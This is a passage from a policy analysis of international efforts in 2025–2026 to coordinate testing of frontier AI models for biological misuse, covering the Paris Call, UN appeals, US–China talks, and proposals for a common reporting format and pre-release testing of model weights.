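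INHR's recommendations appeared on a UN website for disarmament meetings in December 2025. Fourteen organisations endorsed them, including some from China, Russia, India and the United States. The recommendations call for governments to make high-priority safety evaluations routine and to decide what should follow when one reveals a capability of concern. They also include considering limits on access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data.

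INHR's wording on international measures is weaker. INHR asks governments to "investigate" possible agreements through dialogues, and to consider a process for giving members of the Biological Weapons Convention scientific advice on AI. No government has endorsed the document, so it binds nobody. But it is good evidence that specialists from rival countries can agree on domestic testing of models, even if they are less sure what countries should ask of one another.

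National leaders used stronger language in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September, calling for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The initial list included leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave a count of 21 countries the next day. The US and China were not on the list. The leaders didn't promise to pass a testing law or say which capability thresholds they had in mind.

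The Paris Call followed on 9 November. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with a particular focus on misuse, including biological misuse (Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools. In biology, much of that material could be hazardous, so the repository may need tiers of access like those the Frontier Model Forum has proposed.

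The declaration has several gaps. Developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from downloadable models, but they don't promise to test such models before release. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that signatories have no shared limit on risk and that a French safety group complained that the agreement is too weak.

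Verification received similarly little attention. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need urgent results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), posted the same day, omits the word from that passage. The signatories haven't agreed on any method of verification, so neither wording helps much.

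Support for the declaration has grown, so published counts differ. Canada listed six governments and ten companies on the first day, and the Dutch list included nine governments a day later. By 23 November Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed on the first day. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the US did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

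Guterres wants a wider agreement. In Barbados on 23 November, he asked UN members to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, which he wanted countries to finish within a year. It would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that he suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight.

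The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also warned that AI could amplify risks in the life sciences. But a Secretary-General can only ask countries to adopt the framework, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for it.

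Separately, the US and China agreed in September to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a line for reporting incidents to each other, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before the two presidents met again in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

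The agreement Bessent described afterwards was about military AI instead. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. An exchange of testing practices would still be valuable because the two countries develop many of the most capable models, but either government could take part without changing anything.

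| Initiative | Who takes part | What they have committed to |
|---|---|---|
| NTI and Concordia AI working group | Evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US | Limits on what they share; any guidance will be voluntary |
| Network of government AI institutes | Ten members, including the US but not China | Technical cooperation, with no duty to act on results |
| INHR recommendations | Fourteen organisations | Nothing binding; they advise governments |
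| September leaders' call | 20 countries and the European Commission at first | Nothing binding; they call for mandatory testing |
| Paris Call | 18 leaders and 11 AI leaders by late November | A political promise to build a common framework and publish non-sensitive findings |
| Guterres's appeal | Addressed to all UN members | Nothing so far |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Talks and an incident channel, but no tests |

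### Which agreement could come first?

A common format for reporting biological tests could be ready within about a year. STREAM already provides most of the content for capability benchmarks, the working group plans a template, and the Paris signatories have promised a standard format for their findings. Combining these would be mainly technical work and would require no new law. Deciding how to treat confidential details would be harder, but the drafters could start with the fields that most evaluators are willing to publish.

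The EU could then give the format legal force. Its AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to use standardised, up-to-date methods, so its AI Office could recommend the format as one way to comply. A company that filled it in for the EU could send the same document to Canada, Japan or the UK with little extra work. Adoption in one large market might therefore achieve more than a declaration from fifty countries. But most academic models would still fall outside the EU's rules, so their developers would need another reason to use the format, such as a journal's or funder's policy.

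The network of institutes could also run a joint biological testing exercise soon. A downloadable model would be the best subject, because every institute could use identical weights without a company's permission. The institutes could first ask the same public questions under the same settings, then repeat the test under their usual settings. Comparing the differences between their scores in the two rounds would show how much the settings matter. Even this modest experiment would help regulators learn whether they could rely on one another's results before they promised to do so.

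Technical standards will probably take several years, so standards bodies should start with the evaluation procedure while the tests are still changing. Mutual recognition would have to wait until countries agree on methods and on how to inspect evaluators. It would most likely begin among governments that already work closely together, such as the UK, Canada and Japan.

A treaty with verified compliance isn't feasible soon. It would need both the US and China, and neither has signed even the non-binding Paris Call. American public opinion may be less of an obstacle than the government's position. A YouGov poll commissioned by NTI and ReThink Media found that 85% of registered voters supported working with China to reduce AI risks. But both organisations favour such work, and voters can support cooperation in general without accepting foreign inspections of American companies.

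In the meantime, governments could make a narrower promise that the incident channels they are setting up will cover biological near misses. The Paris text names cyber incidents and losses of control over AI, but biology falls only under "other material precursor signals of serious harm". Governments could remove the doubt by adding that a blocked order for dangerous AI-designed DNA counts as such a signal. The US and China could do the same for their own channel, whose announced purpose is broad enough to include biology.

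Governments could also promise that nobody in their countries will release the weights of a highly capable model before it has been tested for pandemic-related capabilities. They wouldn't need to agree on a pass mark, and other countries could rerun public tests on the released weights. The promise would be much weaker than a common threshold, because a developer could still release a model with worrying results. But it would cover the models that no government can recall, and the developer would at least have to look at the results before releasing them.

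The UK wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The US and China are both members, so the G20 is a better place to seek these promises than the Paris process, unless either country changes its position on signing.
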